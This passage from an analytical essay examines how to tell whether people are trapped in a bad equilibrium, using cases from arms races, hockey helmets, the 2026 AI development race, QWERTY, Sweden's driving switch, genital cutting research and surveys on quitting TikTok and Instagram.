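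The politicians Plous surveyed had good reason to describe themselves as peaceful and the other side as aggressive, since an aggressive opponent would justify the weapons they had already voted for. Propaganda would therefore produce the same two findings that make up a perceptual dilemma. The Soviet evidence is weaker still, because it comes from surrogates, who could only report what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. The surveys show that the Prisoner's Dilemma was not the only plausible account of the arms race, but they can't establish that both governments would have disarmed if each had been sure the other would. The 1987 experiment shows what would help if the race were a perceptual dilemma, but it can't show whether it was one, because Plous chose the payoffs.

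Acts that require a sacrifice are harder to fake. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections in a treaty that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. A government that wanted superiority would have had little reason to do either. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and, as Jervis notes, a state with pressing needs at home finds weapons more costly. The Soviet ranking of outcomes may therefore have changed in the late 1980s, which would make the cuts weak evidence of what the government wanted in 1975. A state can also use a concession to lure its rival into disarming. By the payoffs above, even a state that wants superiority would accept one bad year if its rival then disarmed and it could rearm unnoticed for long enough. A state's behavior after its rival has made cuts too is therefore the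 most informative evidence.

### Hockey helmets

People compete for position much as states compete for security. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a news item about a professional ice hockey player who had suffered a serious head injury. Most players at the time wore no helmet. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish to go without, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

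If the other players agreed with that player, playing without helmets was a trapped equilibrium. Economists who retell the story often add that players voted for a helmet rule by secret ballot. Such a vote would be much better evidence than Schelling's own, which was a magazine's account of what players thought.

What happened later doesn't fit the story neatly. When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, roughly 70% of players already wore them. They had switched one at a time, which people in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not do. The fear of looking timid probably faded as more players wore helmets, which makes the case more like lock-in than like the lake. The league did the same with visors, requiring them from 2013 with the agreement of the players' association, when nearly three quarters of players already wore one.

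Both rules exempted established players. The association's agreement is therefore weaker evidence, because a veteran who backed the visor rule was restricting newcomers and not himself.

The exemption did provide evidence about the preferences of the few players who used it. The last player without a helmet retired in 1997, and by then other players' habits could not explain his choice. He most likely preferred to play without one. When most players went without helmets, an observer could not have distinguished a player with that preference from teammates who were waiting for a rule requiring helmets.

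### Long hours and relative position

The same question arises on a larger scale with working hours. Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. Dasdan calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, yet annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. People may have preferred more goods to more free time. Dasdan argues instead that competition between firms turns productivity gains into more output even when firms and workers would all be better off with shorter hours. He shows that this is possible in a simplified model but does not establish that it happened.

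*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) reports a survey of associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners, at two large American law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will keep working hard. They can't observe that trait directly, so they treat long hours as a sign of it. Associates who would rather work less then work long hours to appear hardworking. A firm can't easily fix this by offering shorter days, because it would attract the people it is trying to screen out.

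The researchers asked associates whether they would prefer a 5% raise or 5% fewer hours at the same pay. About two thirds chose fewer hours. This is good evidence that the long days don't reflect how associates value their time. It is weaker evidence that the firm as a whole is trapped, because partners gain from the hours associates would like to cut, and the arrangement is contested if partners would defend it.

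Concern with rank itself can also lead people to work long hours. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. Respondents also chose between having two weeks of holiday while others had one and having four weeks while others had eight. Fewer than one in five chose the shorter holiday.

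Economists call something a positional good if people value it for how it compares with what others have. In this survey, income was far more positional than holidays. People with such preferences could easily work too much by their own standards. Suppose two colleagues are each deciding whether to work late. Whoever does so gives up free time worth 2, earns pay worth 1, and gains 2 from moving ahead of the other, who loses 2 from falling behind. Each is better off by 1 working late, whatever the other does, so both work late. Neither gets ahead, and each ends up at −1 instead of the 0 they would have had if both had gone home.

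Suppose a second pair don't care about rank but value the extra pay at 3. They also gain 1 by working late, and they end up at +1. Their timesheets would look identical to the first pair's. Solnick and Hemenway could distinguish the two cases because their question varied both the respondent's income and other people's. This method can be used for much more than questions of rank. However, their respondents all came from one school and were choosing between imaginary worlds.

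### The race to build AI

The companies developing the most capable AI models say they are in a race, and in 2026 several of their leaders called for it to slow down. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of a social dilemma if its payoffs meet certain conditions. Whether they do depends partly on what each developer wants.

In July, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow everyone down. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. The statement counts against the idea that everyone at these companies wants the race. But the signatories asked for the option to slow down and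 didn't commit to using it, and employees don't set their companies' policies.

The chief executives followed in September. *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. The next day Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called for a slower pace and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, the one step that didn't depend on anyone else.

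*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within a day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted three words of support. It also reports that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to permit safety talks. As long as the law is an obstacle, the lack of an agreement is poor evidence that the companies don't want one.

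A few days later, Altman went further, writing that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He also said that the shift would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

A developer that wanted to win could have made all of these statements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for slowing it. A limit that keeps every developer in place benefits the leader. The terms of a proposal can help show whether a leader who supports it wants to slow down. Amodei later suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next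 one. This would slow the company with the strongest model most, so a leader's support for it is stronger evidence than support for a general freeze.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators have begun work inside the company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's main announcement, that Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

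Others expect a much smaller effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legal waiting period would delay it by about two months.

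The two assessments measure different things. A six-week delay could lose a company customers while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive, and the loss of customers is what bears on the company's preferences. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a delay may improve its reputation enough to offset some of that loss. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. A single act can also be unrepresentative of how a company usually behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

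The evidence moderately favours the view that Anthropic would rather slow down with its American rivals than race them. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep an agreement it could secretly break, which is what distinguishes a Stag Hunt from a Prisoner's Dilemma. Letting evaluators in makes secret cheating harder, which slightly favours the Stag Hunt. The evidence about OpenAI consists more of promises, so it supports the same conclusion less strongly. We can conclude almost nothing about xAI from Musk's three words.

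Amodei seems to rank the outcomes of a race with China differently. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is close to wanting superiority, with cooperation on some shared dangers. One developer can therefore have different preferences in two races, and an observer who looked for a single preference about "the AI race" would misdescribe both.

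Which alternative to the race we ask about also matters. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would go ahead. That is an objection to stopping while others continue. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, which would apply even if everyone stopped. For him, the present race may be a trap compared with a slower one, but apparently not compared with a halt. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time for an international deal.

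Another commenter on the post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with illustrative numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The argument is sound on those numbers, but like the British railway memorandum of 1903, it gives no figure for what happens if everybody slows down. Without that figure, the argument explains why a developer keeps racing but not whether it wants the race.

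Anthropic's next training run is due to start in January. If its rivals have slowed by then, a company with Stag Hunt preferences would be willing to wait longer, while one with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences would use the chance to pull ahead. If they haven't, both kinds of company would probably start the run.

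## Evidence from lock-in

People locked in to a standard or custom stay with it because others do, so their staying reveals little about what they want. But an observer can learn something from when they switch.

Lock-in often starts with a network effect, which makes a product more useful to each person as more people use it. Telephones work this way, and social media platforms may keep their users for the same reason.

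### When switching starts to pay

In the beach example, suppose each of the ten boats earns 1 for every other boat on the same beach, and 3 more if it lands on the beach by the road.

| Other boats at the road beach | Payoff from the muddy beach | Payoff from the road beach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 |

A boat that moves alone drops from 9 to 3. Once more than three of the other nine have moved, it pays to follow them. This tipping threshold, as a share of the others, is

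½ × (1 − a/n),

where a is the advantage of the new option (3) and n is the value of having all the others do the same as you (9). Here it comes to one third.

A small accident can determine where everyone ends up. Suppose the boats arrive one at a time and each crew chooses the beach that pays more, given who is already there. If four boats had settled on the mud before anyone built the road, the fifth crew would get 4 there and 3 at the road beach, so it would join them, and so would every crew after it. If only two had settled there, the third crew would choose the road beach and the rest would follow.

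*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) gives nuclear power as a real example. Most reactors today use ordinary water, partly because Hyman Rickover, a US Navy captain, favoured that design for early reactors. Heijmans cites research that found two rival designs technically and economically better. The evidence for that has to come from engineering, since the number of reactors of each design doesn't show which is best.

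If all ten boats are on the mud, the observer can infer only that a is below 9, because otherwise a boat would leave even if no others did. The road beach could be better by 3 or worse by 3. Seeing the boats switch beaches would reveal more. If the rest moved as soon as four had gone, a would be about 3, provided that company is worth as much on one beach as on the other. Without that assumption, the threshold can mislead. Each of the stag hunters described earlier had to be more than 55% sure that the other would hunt stag before doing so, although both liked hunting stag together best.

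### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces the layout to the typewriter inventor Christopher Latham Sholes, who rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival layouts soon appeared on machines that didn't have the jamming problem, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

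David's explanation is that touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s, was developed on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change a machine's keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. David concludes that competition drove the industry to "the wrong system".

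This history explains how QWERTY could have survived even if it was worse, but it doesn't show that it was worse. For that, David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's keyboard layout. According to these experiments, faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a shorter version of their argument for *Reason*, they explain the problems with a Navy study that compared the two keyboards. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last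 four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the study himself.

Later studies found much less:

| Study | Result of retraining on Dvorak |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration, 1950s | Ten typists needed over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY |
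| Western Electric, 1973 | Six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |

These results make a ten-day payback very hard to believe. They are less useful for judging which layout a beginner should learn, because all three studies retrained people who were used to QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis address that question by citing studies of hand and finger movements, which found that the layouts differed by only a few percentage points.

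A difference that small could still matter to some people. If Dvorak is 3% faster and takes 100 hours to learn, someone who types four hours a day, 230 days a year, recovers the time in just under four years. Someone who types one hour a day needs about 15 years. A typist could therefore wish they had learned Dvorak as a child and still be right to stay with QWERTY. That typist isn't in a trapped equilibrium, because retraining would take as long even if everyone switched together.

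Computers provide a better test because anyone can now change a keyboard's layout in software, so the main remaining obstacle to switching alone is learning the new layout. David noted in 1985 that an Apple computer had a built-in switch for this, and doubted that people would use it often. Few people have taken up Dvorak since. Typists no longer have to wait for offices to buy different machines, so their choice is decent evidence that they don't expect much benefit from switching. An observer can often look for people for whom the network effect is weak and see what they choose.

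None of this disproves David's account of how the layout spread, since chance and habit can fix a standard even if keeping it does little harm. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations to check stories about QWERTY's origins and found strong support for David's arguments.

### Sweden changes sides

Driving sides are a purer coordination problem than keyboards. Swedes drove on the left until 1967. Their neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right.

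In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters rejected a change to driving on the right, on a turnout of 53%. They were voting on whether everyone should change at once, and traffic data could not have revealed their preference on that. Judging by the result, driving on the left was closer to a state people endorsed than to a trap, though an observer might well have called it one.

But the voters were not asked which side they would choose if they were starting afresh. Suppose each driver gains 1 a year from driving on the right and loses 8, once, from changing over. A driver who counts the next ten years gains 2 overall and would vote for the change, while one who counts only five loses 3 and would not, even though both prefer driving on the right.

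Parliament approved the change in 1963, when traffic was growing and delay would have made it more expensive. On 3 September 1967 the whole country switched. Road deaths fell at first but were back near their old level within about two years, so the accident figures aren't clear evidence for either side.

Swedes have driven on the right ever since, but this is no better evidence of their preferences than driving on the left was before. Switching back would be expensive too, and people can grow to like a convention they are unable to change.

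### Female genital cutting

Some researchers think the marriage market can lock in a harmful custom. Female genital cutting means removing or injuring a girl's external genitalia for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that the practice is a convention like footbinding in China. In his account, parents cut their daughters, even if they oppose it, because they expect other families to reject an uncut bride.

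Mackie's main evidence is how quickly footbinding ended. Emperors had tried and failed to ban it as early as 1665. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Reformers had formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie explains that such a society can succeed well before it reaches the tipping threshold, because it needs only enough families for their children to find good matches among themselves. It can then recruit others.

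The anthropologist Hill Gates disagrees about the cause. Almost none of the people in Gates's survey recalled hearing any campaign against footbinding. Gates thinks the custom declined because factory goods replaced what girls with bound feet had made at home. If so, each family's own reasons for binding changed, and nobody had to escape a convention. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced the countryside indirectly.

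Mackie also describes "belief traps", in which people can't find out what the alternative is like. When an interviewer asked Sudanese women who had undergone the most severe form of cutting about urinating, they said it was normal. When asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Their acceptance of the custom is therefore poor evidence that they would endorse it if informed.

In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the convention account in Sudan. In the simple model they started from, a successful marriage is worth b to a family, cutting lowers the family's payoff by c, and children can marry only into families with the same practice. Not cutting is then the better choice once the share of other families that don't cut exceeds ½ × (1 − c/b), which is the beach formula again. If c is a third of b, the threshold is one third.

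In this model, a community below the threshold moves towards everyone cutting, and one above it moves towards no one cutting. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, the version published in 2015, states the two resulting predictions, that communities should have very low or very high rates of cutting and that a sharp discontinuity should separate the two kinds.

Parents may not answer honestly when asked about cutting, so the researchers looked for other signs. In Gezira state, families put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The study covered about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities. The researchers photographed the girls' feet, and doctors asked them whether they had been "purified", the local term for being cut.

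One community had an estimated rate of 100%, and the rest were spread smoothly between the extremes, with no discontinuity. A statistical model that let every community differ fitted far better than one with two types of community, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

A community could still contain two separate marriage pools, one of families who cut their daughters and one of families who don't. To check this, Efferson and colleagues gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, one favouring cut girls and the other uncut girls, but the scores formed a single cluster near the middle. They conclude that families who cut are not simply stuck together in a bad equilibrium, although marriage prospects may matter to some of them.

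This is strong evidence against the simple model, which gives every family the same b and c, but weaker evidence against lock-in in general. Suppose that in one community 30% of families would always cut, 30% never would, and 40% do whatever most others do. The rate can then settle at either 30% or 70%. If the three proportions vary between communities, the rates could spread out smoothly even though many families are following the majority.

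The difference matters for anyone trying to end the practice. Mackie's account supports public declarations, at which many families announce together that they will stop. The main example in Mackie's later work is villages in Senegal that devised their own pledges. But if families differ in what they value, a declaration may attract only those already inclined to stop, according to the University of Zurich's summary of the Sudanese study. The study didn't compare interventions, so it doesn't show which works best.

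Calling this a trap assumes that nearly all families want to stop, but some in Gezira may value cutting for religious or other reasons. Families seem to disagree about the practice more than they are trapped in it. The parents' choices also don't show what the girls want, and the girls bear most of the harm without making the decision.

### Groups that keep a harmful norm

In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' preferences and see whether a group keeps a norm that no longer suits anyone. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, did this with 1,020 people in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

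In each round, every participant met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first. Then, one by one and in random order, participants began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was higher for a person whose colour few others chose. Participants knew how the preferences would change, so ignorance of the change can't explain why a group stayed with blue.

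The tipping threshold has the same form as before, with the benefit of the preferred colour as a and the maximum penalty as n. But somebody has to go first, and that depends on how much they think it will speed up the change. These figures follow from the researchers' formula if people expect, on average, to bring the change forward by one round, with a standard deviation of one:

| Tipping threshold | Rounds a person must expect to save before going first | Share willing to go first |
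|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.9 | 56% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 31% |
| 43% | 6.1 | Almost none |

Andreoni and colleagues therefore predicted that groups would abandon blue if the threshold was below about 35% and keep it otherwise. The prediction was right for 96% of the groups.

An observer who recorded only a stuck group's colour choices would see blue from start to finish. The record wouldn't show that the early choices reflected what people liked and the late ones no longer did.

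Penalties were also misleading evidence of preferences. In some groups, participants decided how heavily to penalize people who failed to match, and they set the penalties too high, which kept the harmful norm in place. On the lake, paying to restrain others was a sign that people disliked heavy fishing. Here, people who would have gained from green helped punish those who chose it, so punishing a deviation doesn't prove that the punisher likes the norm.

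*Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, describes a more encouraging laboratory result. In an experiment published in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market stuck with an inferior product. Groups can get stuck, but the existence of a better alternative doesn't by itself make that likely. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, whether groups got stuck depended on how heavily the first people to leave were penalized.

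Those who left first tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more, and they may not have wanted green any more than the others did. Dissent is also not always evidence of a trap. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* studies people who always oppose the status quo. They can lead a group out of a bad norm, but they would also oppose a good one.

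The size of the incentive that gets a group to change is also a poor guide to how much its members wanted the change. In an example from Heijmans, two people can each pay a cost c to join a project that gives each of them b if both join. When they are slightly unsure about the payoffs, a subsidy of c − b/2 is enough to get both to join. If c is 6 and b is 10, joining together leaves each of them 4 better off even without a subsidy, and the subsidy that gets them to join is only 1. An observer who saw that subsidy and treated them as two separate buyers would think the project was worth almost nothing to them.

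A custom can also suit some people better than others. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) simulated 24 learning agents that ate berries and could replant them in any of five colours. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour. Each agent got a reward of 2 for its favourite colour and 1 for the others, and the favourites were split evenly among four of the colours. The agents learned to settle on a shared colour, even when it wasn't their favourite.

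If the whole field is red, an observer who assumes that the agents like red best is wrong about 18 of the 24. Changing to blue would help six agents and hurt six, so the red field is a contested state. If the agents had instead settled on the fifth colour, which is nobody's favourite, changing to any other colour would help six and hurt none once they had replanted.

### Comparing similar places

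An observer can sometimes detect coordination by comparing places with similar conditions. People in Britain and France need much the same things from a road, yet they drive on opposite sides, so the difference is unlikely to reflect taste.

Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, used this idea to study when American radio stations play their advertisements. Stations in one city often play them at the same time. They might be trying to match each other, so that listeners who change stations to avoid advertisements hear others instead. Or each station might have the same independent reason to prefer that time. In that case, stations in similar cities should choose it too, whereas stations that are matching each other can settle on different times in different cities.

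Suppose that each city has ten stations and two possible times, neither better than the other. If the stations choose independently, at least nine of the ten will pick the same time in only about 2% of cities. If they want to match strongly enough that each picks the local favourite 93% of the time, at least nine will agree in about 85% of cities. If half the cities favour each time, the national average would still be 50% and would not reveal this clustering.

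Sweeting found that stations want to play their commercials at the same time, though they coordinate far from perfectly. The method depends on the cities being otherwise alike, because a local difference, such as when people drive to work, could also make commercial times differ between cities.

It also can't show whether people are in the better equilibrium, or whom that equilibrium is better for. Matching is better for advertisers, who want listeners to hear their commercials, than for listeners trying to avoid them.

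### What a sorted city reveals

Schelling showed how people can sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods without wanting to. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. In later computer versions, where counters move only if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, they typically end up with about 70%. Each move leaves the old neighbourhood less mixed, which can cause other counters to move.

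People may end up in a divided city even if they prefer a mixed one. Suppose that everyone gets 10 from living in an evenly mixed neighbourhood, and that this payoff falls steadily to 6 as their own group's share rises to 100%, and to 2 as it shrinks to zero. If one neighbourhood drops to 45% group A while another rises to 55%, a member of group A gets 9.2 in the first and 9.6 in the second, so some of them move. The gap widens until the groups live apart and everyone gets 6 instead of 10.

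Nobody will move back alone, because their payoff would be 2. But the better state is unstable here, unlike at the road beach, because small changes can restart the sorting. The map would look the same if people really wanted to live apart.

Surveys can help to tell them apart. In 1976, Reynolds Farley and colleagues showed people in the Detroit area drawings of neighbourhoods with different numbers of black and white households. Among black respondents, 63% chose an even mix as their favourite. White respondents were much less willing to live in mixed areas:

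| Black households in the neighbourhood | White respondents who would try to leave | White respondents who would not move in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 15 | 24% | 50% |
| 5 of 15 | 41% | 73% |
| 8 of 15 | 64% | 84% |

At 3 of 15, three quarters of the white residents would stay, but half of the white people who might replace those who left would refuse to move in. The neighbourhood could then drift towards 5 of 15, where more white residents would leave, even though most residents might have been content with the original mix.

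However, not everyone in Detroit wanted to escape segregation. Most white respondents said they would leave a neighborhood with the even mix that most black respondents liked best. Discrimination by lenders, landlords and estate agents also limited where black families could live, so they did not choose their addresses freely.

When the researchers repeated the survey in 1992, the share of white respondents who would try to leave a neighbourhood with 5 black households out of 15 had fallen from 41% to 29%. Detroit was still one of the most segregated metropolitan areas in the country.

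## Asking people about a change that everyone makes at once

An observer can ask a fisher how much they would have to be paid to switch to light fishing if the other nine boats did not, and then how much they would pay, or have to be paid, for all ten boats to switch together. The fishers on the lake and on its twin behave identically, but they would answer the second question differently.

| | The lake | The twin |
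|---|---|---|
| The fisher switches alone | Must be paid 3 | Must be paid 3 |
| All ten switch together | Would pay up to 6 | Must be paid 3 |

A collective counterfactual is a question about a change that everyone makes at once. The price of switching alone gives the same information as behaviour, but the price of switching together also includes the external term, because the other nine boats change too.

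### The isolation paradox

This distinction came up in a dispute among economists about how much a country should save for future generations. Some thought governments should give the future the same weight that people give it in their own saving. Stephen Marglin objected in 1963 that private saving doesn't show what people would vote for, since someone who won't save more alone may still support a law that requires everyone to save more. Amartya Sen called this the isolation paradox.

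Suppose 100 people can each set aside $1, and each dollar set aside will give the next generation $2. One of them counts a dollar of her own as 1, a dollar belonging to anyone else alive today as 0.1, and a dollar for the next generation as 0.3.

| | Cost to her | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| She saves alone | 1 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| All 100 save | 1 + (99 × 0.1) = 10.9 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 |

She doesn't save, but she would vote for a law that made everyone do so. An observer who looked only at her bank account would underestimate how much she cares about the next generation. Her vote depends on how much she minds other people's sacrifices. If she gave each dollar they lost a weight above about 0.6, she would vote against the law.

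Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguishes this paradox from the assurance problem, which came up earlier with arms races. The woman in the example would rather keep her dollar even if the other 99 people had already saved theirs. In an assurance problem, she would willingly save hers once they had. To tell the two apart, an observer needs a third price, for changing after everyone else has changed.

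### Three prices for one app

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students for all three prices for TikTok and Instagram. Some invented payoffs show how the prices can point in different directions. They are in dollars, compared with a campus where nobody uses the app:

| | Everyone else uses it | Nobody else uses it |
|---|---|---|
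| The student uses it | −10 | 30 |
| The student doesn't | −50 | 0 |

When everyone else uses the app, the student is at −10 and would pay up to 10 for the whole campus to quit. Quitting alone would lose the student a further 40. Economists normally read that 40 as the benefit the student gets from the app, but the loss is there only because being left out is so unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap, in which people use a product although they would be better off if nobody did.

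The researchers surveyed students from 365 universities in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and a separate group of 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. For comparison, they also surveyed 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, because people are less likely to feel left out without one.

The researchers estimated each student's price for quitting alone for four weeks by offering a series of choices between keeping the account and deactivating it for a certain sum. The answers narrowed the price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a selected student whose price was below it would receive the whole offer. Exaggerating their price could therefore only lose students a deal they wanted. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses a similar incentive to price a month without Instagram, giving 1 respondent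 in 100 the chance to be paid for one of their choices.

The joint offer was harder to make believable. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that they would run a large-scale deactivation at any university where they could recruit more than two thirds of the students. They also said that similar studies had taken place and that they expected 90% of participants to comply.

One student, picked at random, would decide for all the participants. The researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for losing the app, so the student did not need to worry about harming them. Students first chose, with no money involved, between everyone deactivating, themselves included, and nobody deactivating. Those who chose deactivation then said whether they would still choose it if they were offered money for everyone to keep their accounts. The largest payment they turned down showed how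 much the joint change was worth to them. If the deciding student went back to the app early, the deactivation would end for everyone and the student would get no payment.

These are the published averages for active users. A negative figure means that users would give up money to have everyone deactivate:

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of quitting alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
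| Price of quitting after the others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Price of everyone quitting together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Median price of everyone quitting together | −$10 | $10 | $30 |
| Share who would choose for everyone to quit without payment | 60% | 46% | 26% |
| Share who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% | 5% |

About 90% of TikTok and Instagram users wanted money to quit alone, so an observer who saw only those answers would conclude that nearly all of them were glad the apps existed. Users' answers about quitting together were very different, at least for TikTok. Non-users felt even more strongly, and on average would have given up $65 to have other students leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

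Subtracting the price of everyone quitting from the price of quitting alone estimates the external term. The average TikTok user needed to be paid $55 to quit alone and would have paid $24 for everyone to quit, so being the only student without TikTok was about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody had it. For Instagram the figure is about $53.

The price of quitting after the others had quit stayed well above zero, and roughly 70% of users on both platforms still wanted to be paid to do it. The study's registry entry, by Bursztyn (2025), uses the term "prisoner's dilemma" for users who would like everyone to quit but would still want to use the app if the others had gone. For them, TikTok is more like the lake than the muddy beach, and a campus that quit together would probably gradually return to it without some form of enforcement.

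These results don't show that either app is a trapped equilibrium. On TikTok, 40% of users would not have chosen the joint deactivation even for four weeks, so users disagree about whether it would be better. The Instagram result is weaker. The average of −$6 has a standard error of about $7, so we can't distinguish it from zero, and the median user wanted $10 to accept a joint deactivation.

### Doubts about the figures

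The joint deactivation never happened. On average, the company that recruited the students had about 7% of a university's undergraduates on its panel, far short of two thirds. Students in the Instagram survey nevertheless put the chance of a joint deactivation at 45% on average. Bursztyn and colleagues did not lie to the students, but they acknowledge that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception".

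Students who thought a joint Instagram deactivation was more likely to happen would pay an average of $19 for it, while the rest would need to be paid an average of $4. The researchers take this as a sign that disbelief led them to underestimate how much students wanted it. Wanting the deactivation could also have made students more likely to believe it would happen.

Another problem is that the scale for quitting alone stopped at zero, since Bursztyn and colleagues couldn't make people pay to do something they could do for free. The scale for quitting together went down to −$200. To check whether this explained the gap, they assumed that everyone who asked for nothing to quit alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average price of quitting alone was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. Adding back students who had failed attention checks or disagreed with their own final answers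 changed the averages by only a few dollars, according to the paper's appendix.

The comparison with Maps is more troubling, because its joint price was also lower than its individual price, by $32, though few people feel excluded for lack of a map app. The students may have disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones, or something about the joint question may lower every answer. If we treated the whole $32 as a distortion and added it back, the average joint prices would become positive, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram. That correction is probably too large, because some of the Maps gap may reflect real preferences. But it shows that the negative averages depend on assuming that the joint question did not distort the answers. The safer finding is that the gap between individual and joint prices is $21 larger for Instagram than for Maps, a difference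 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

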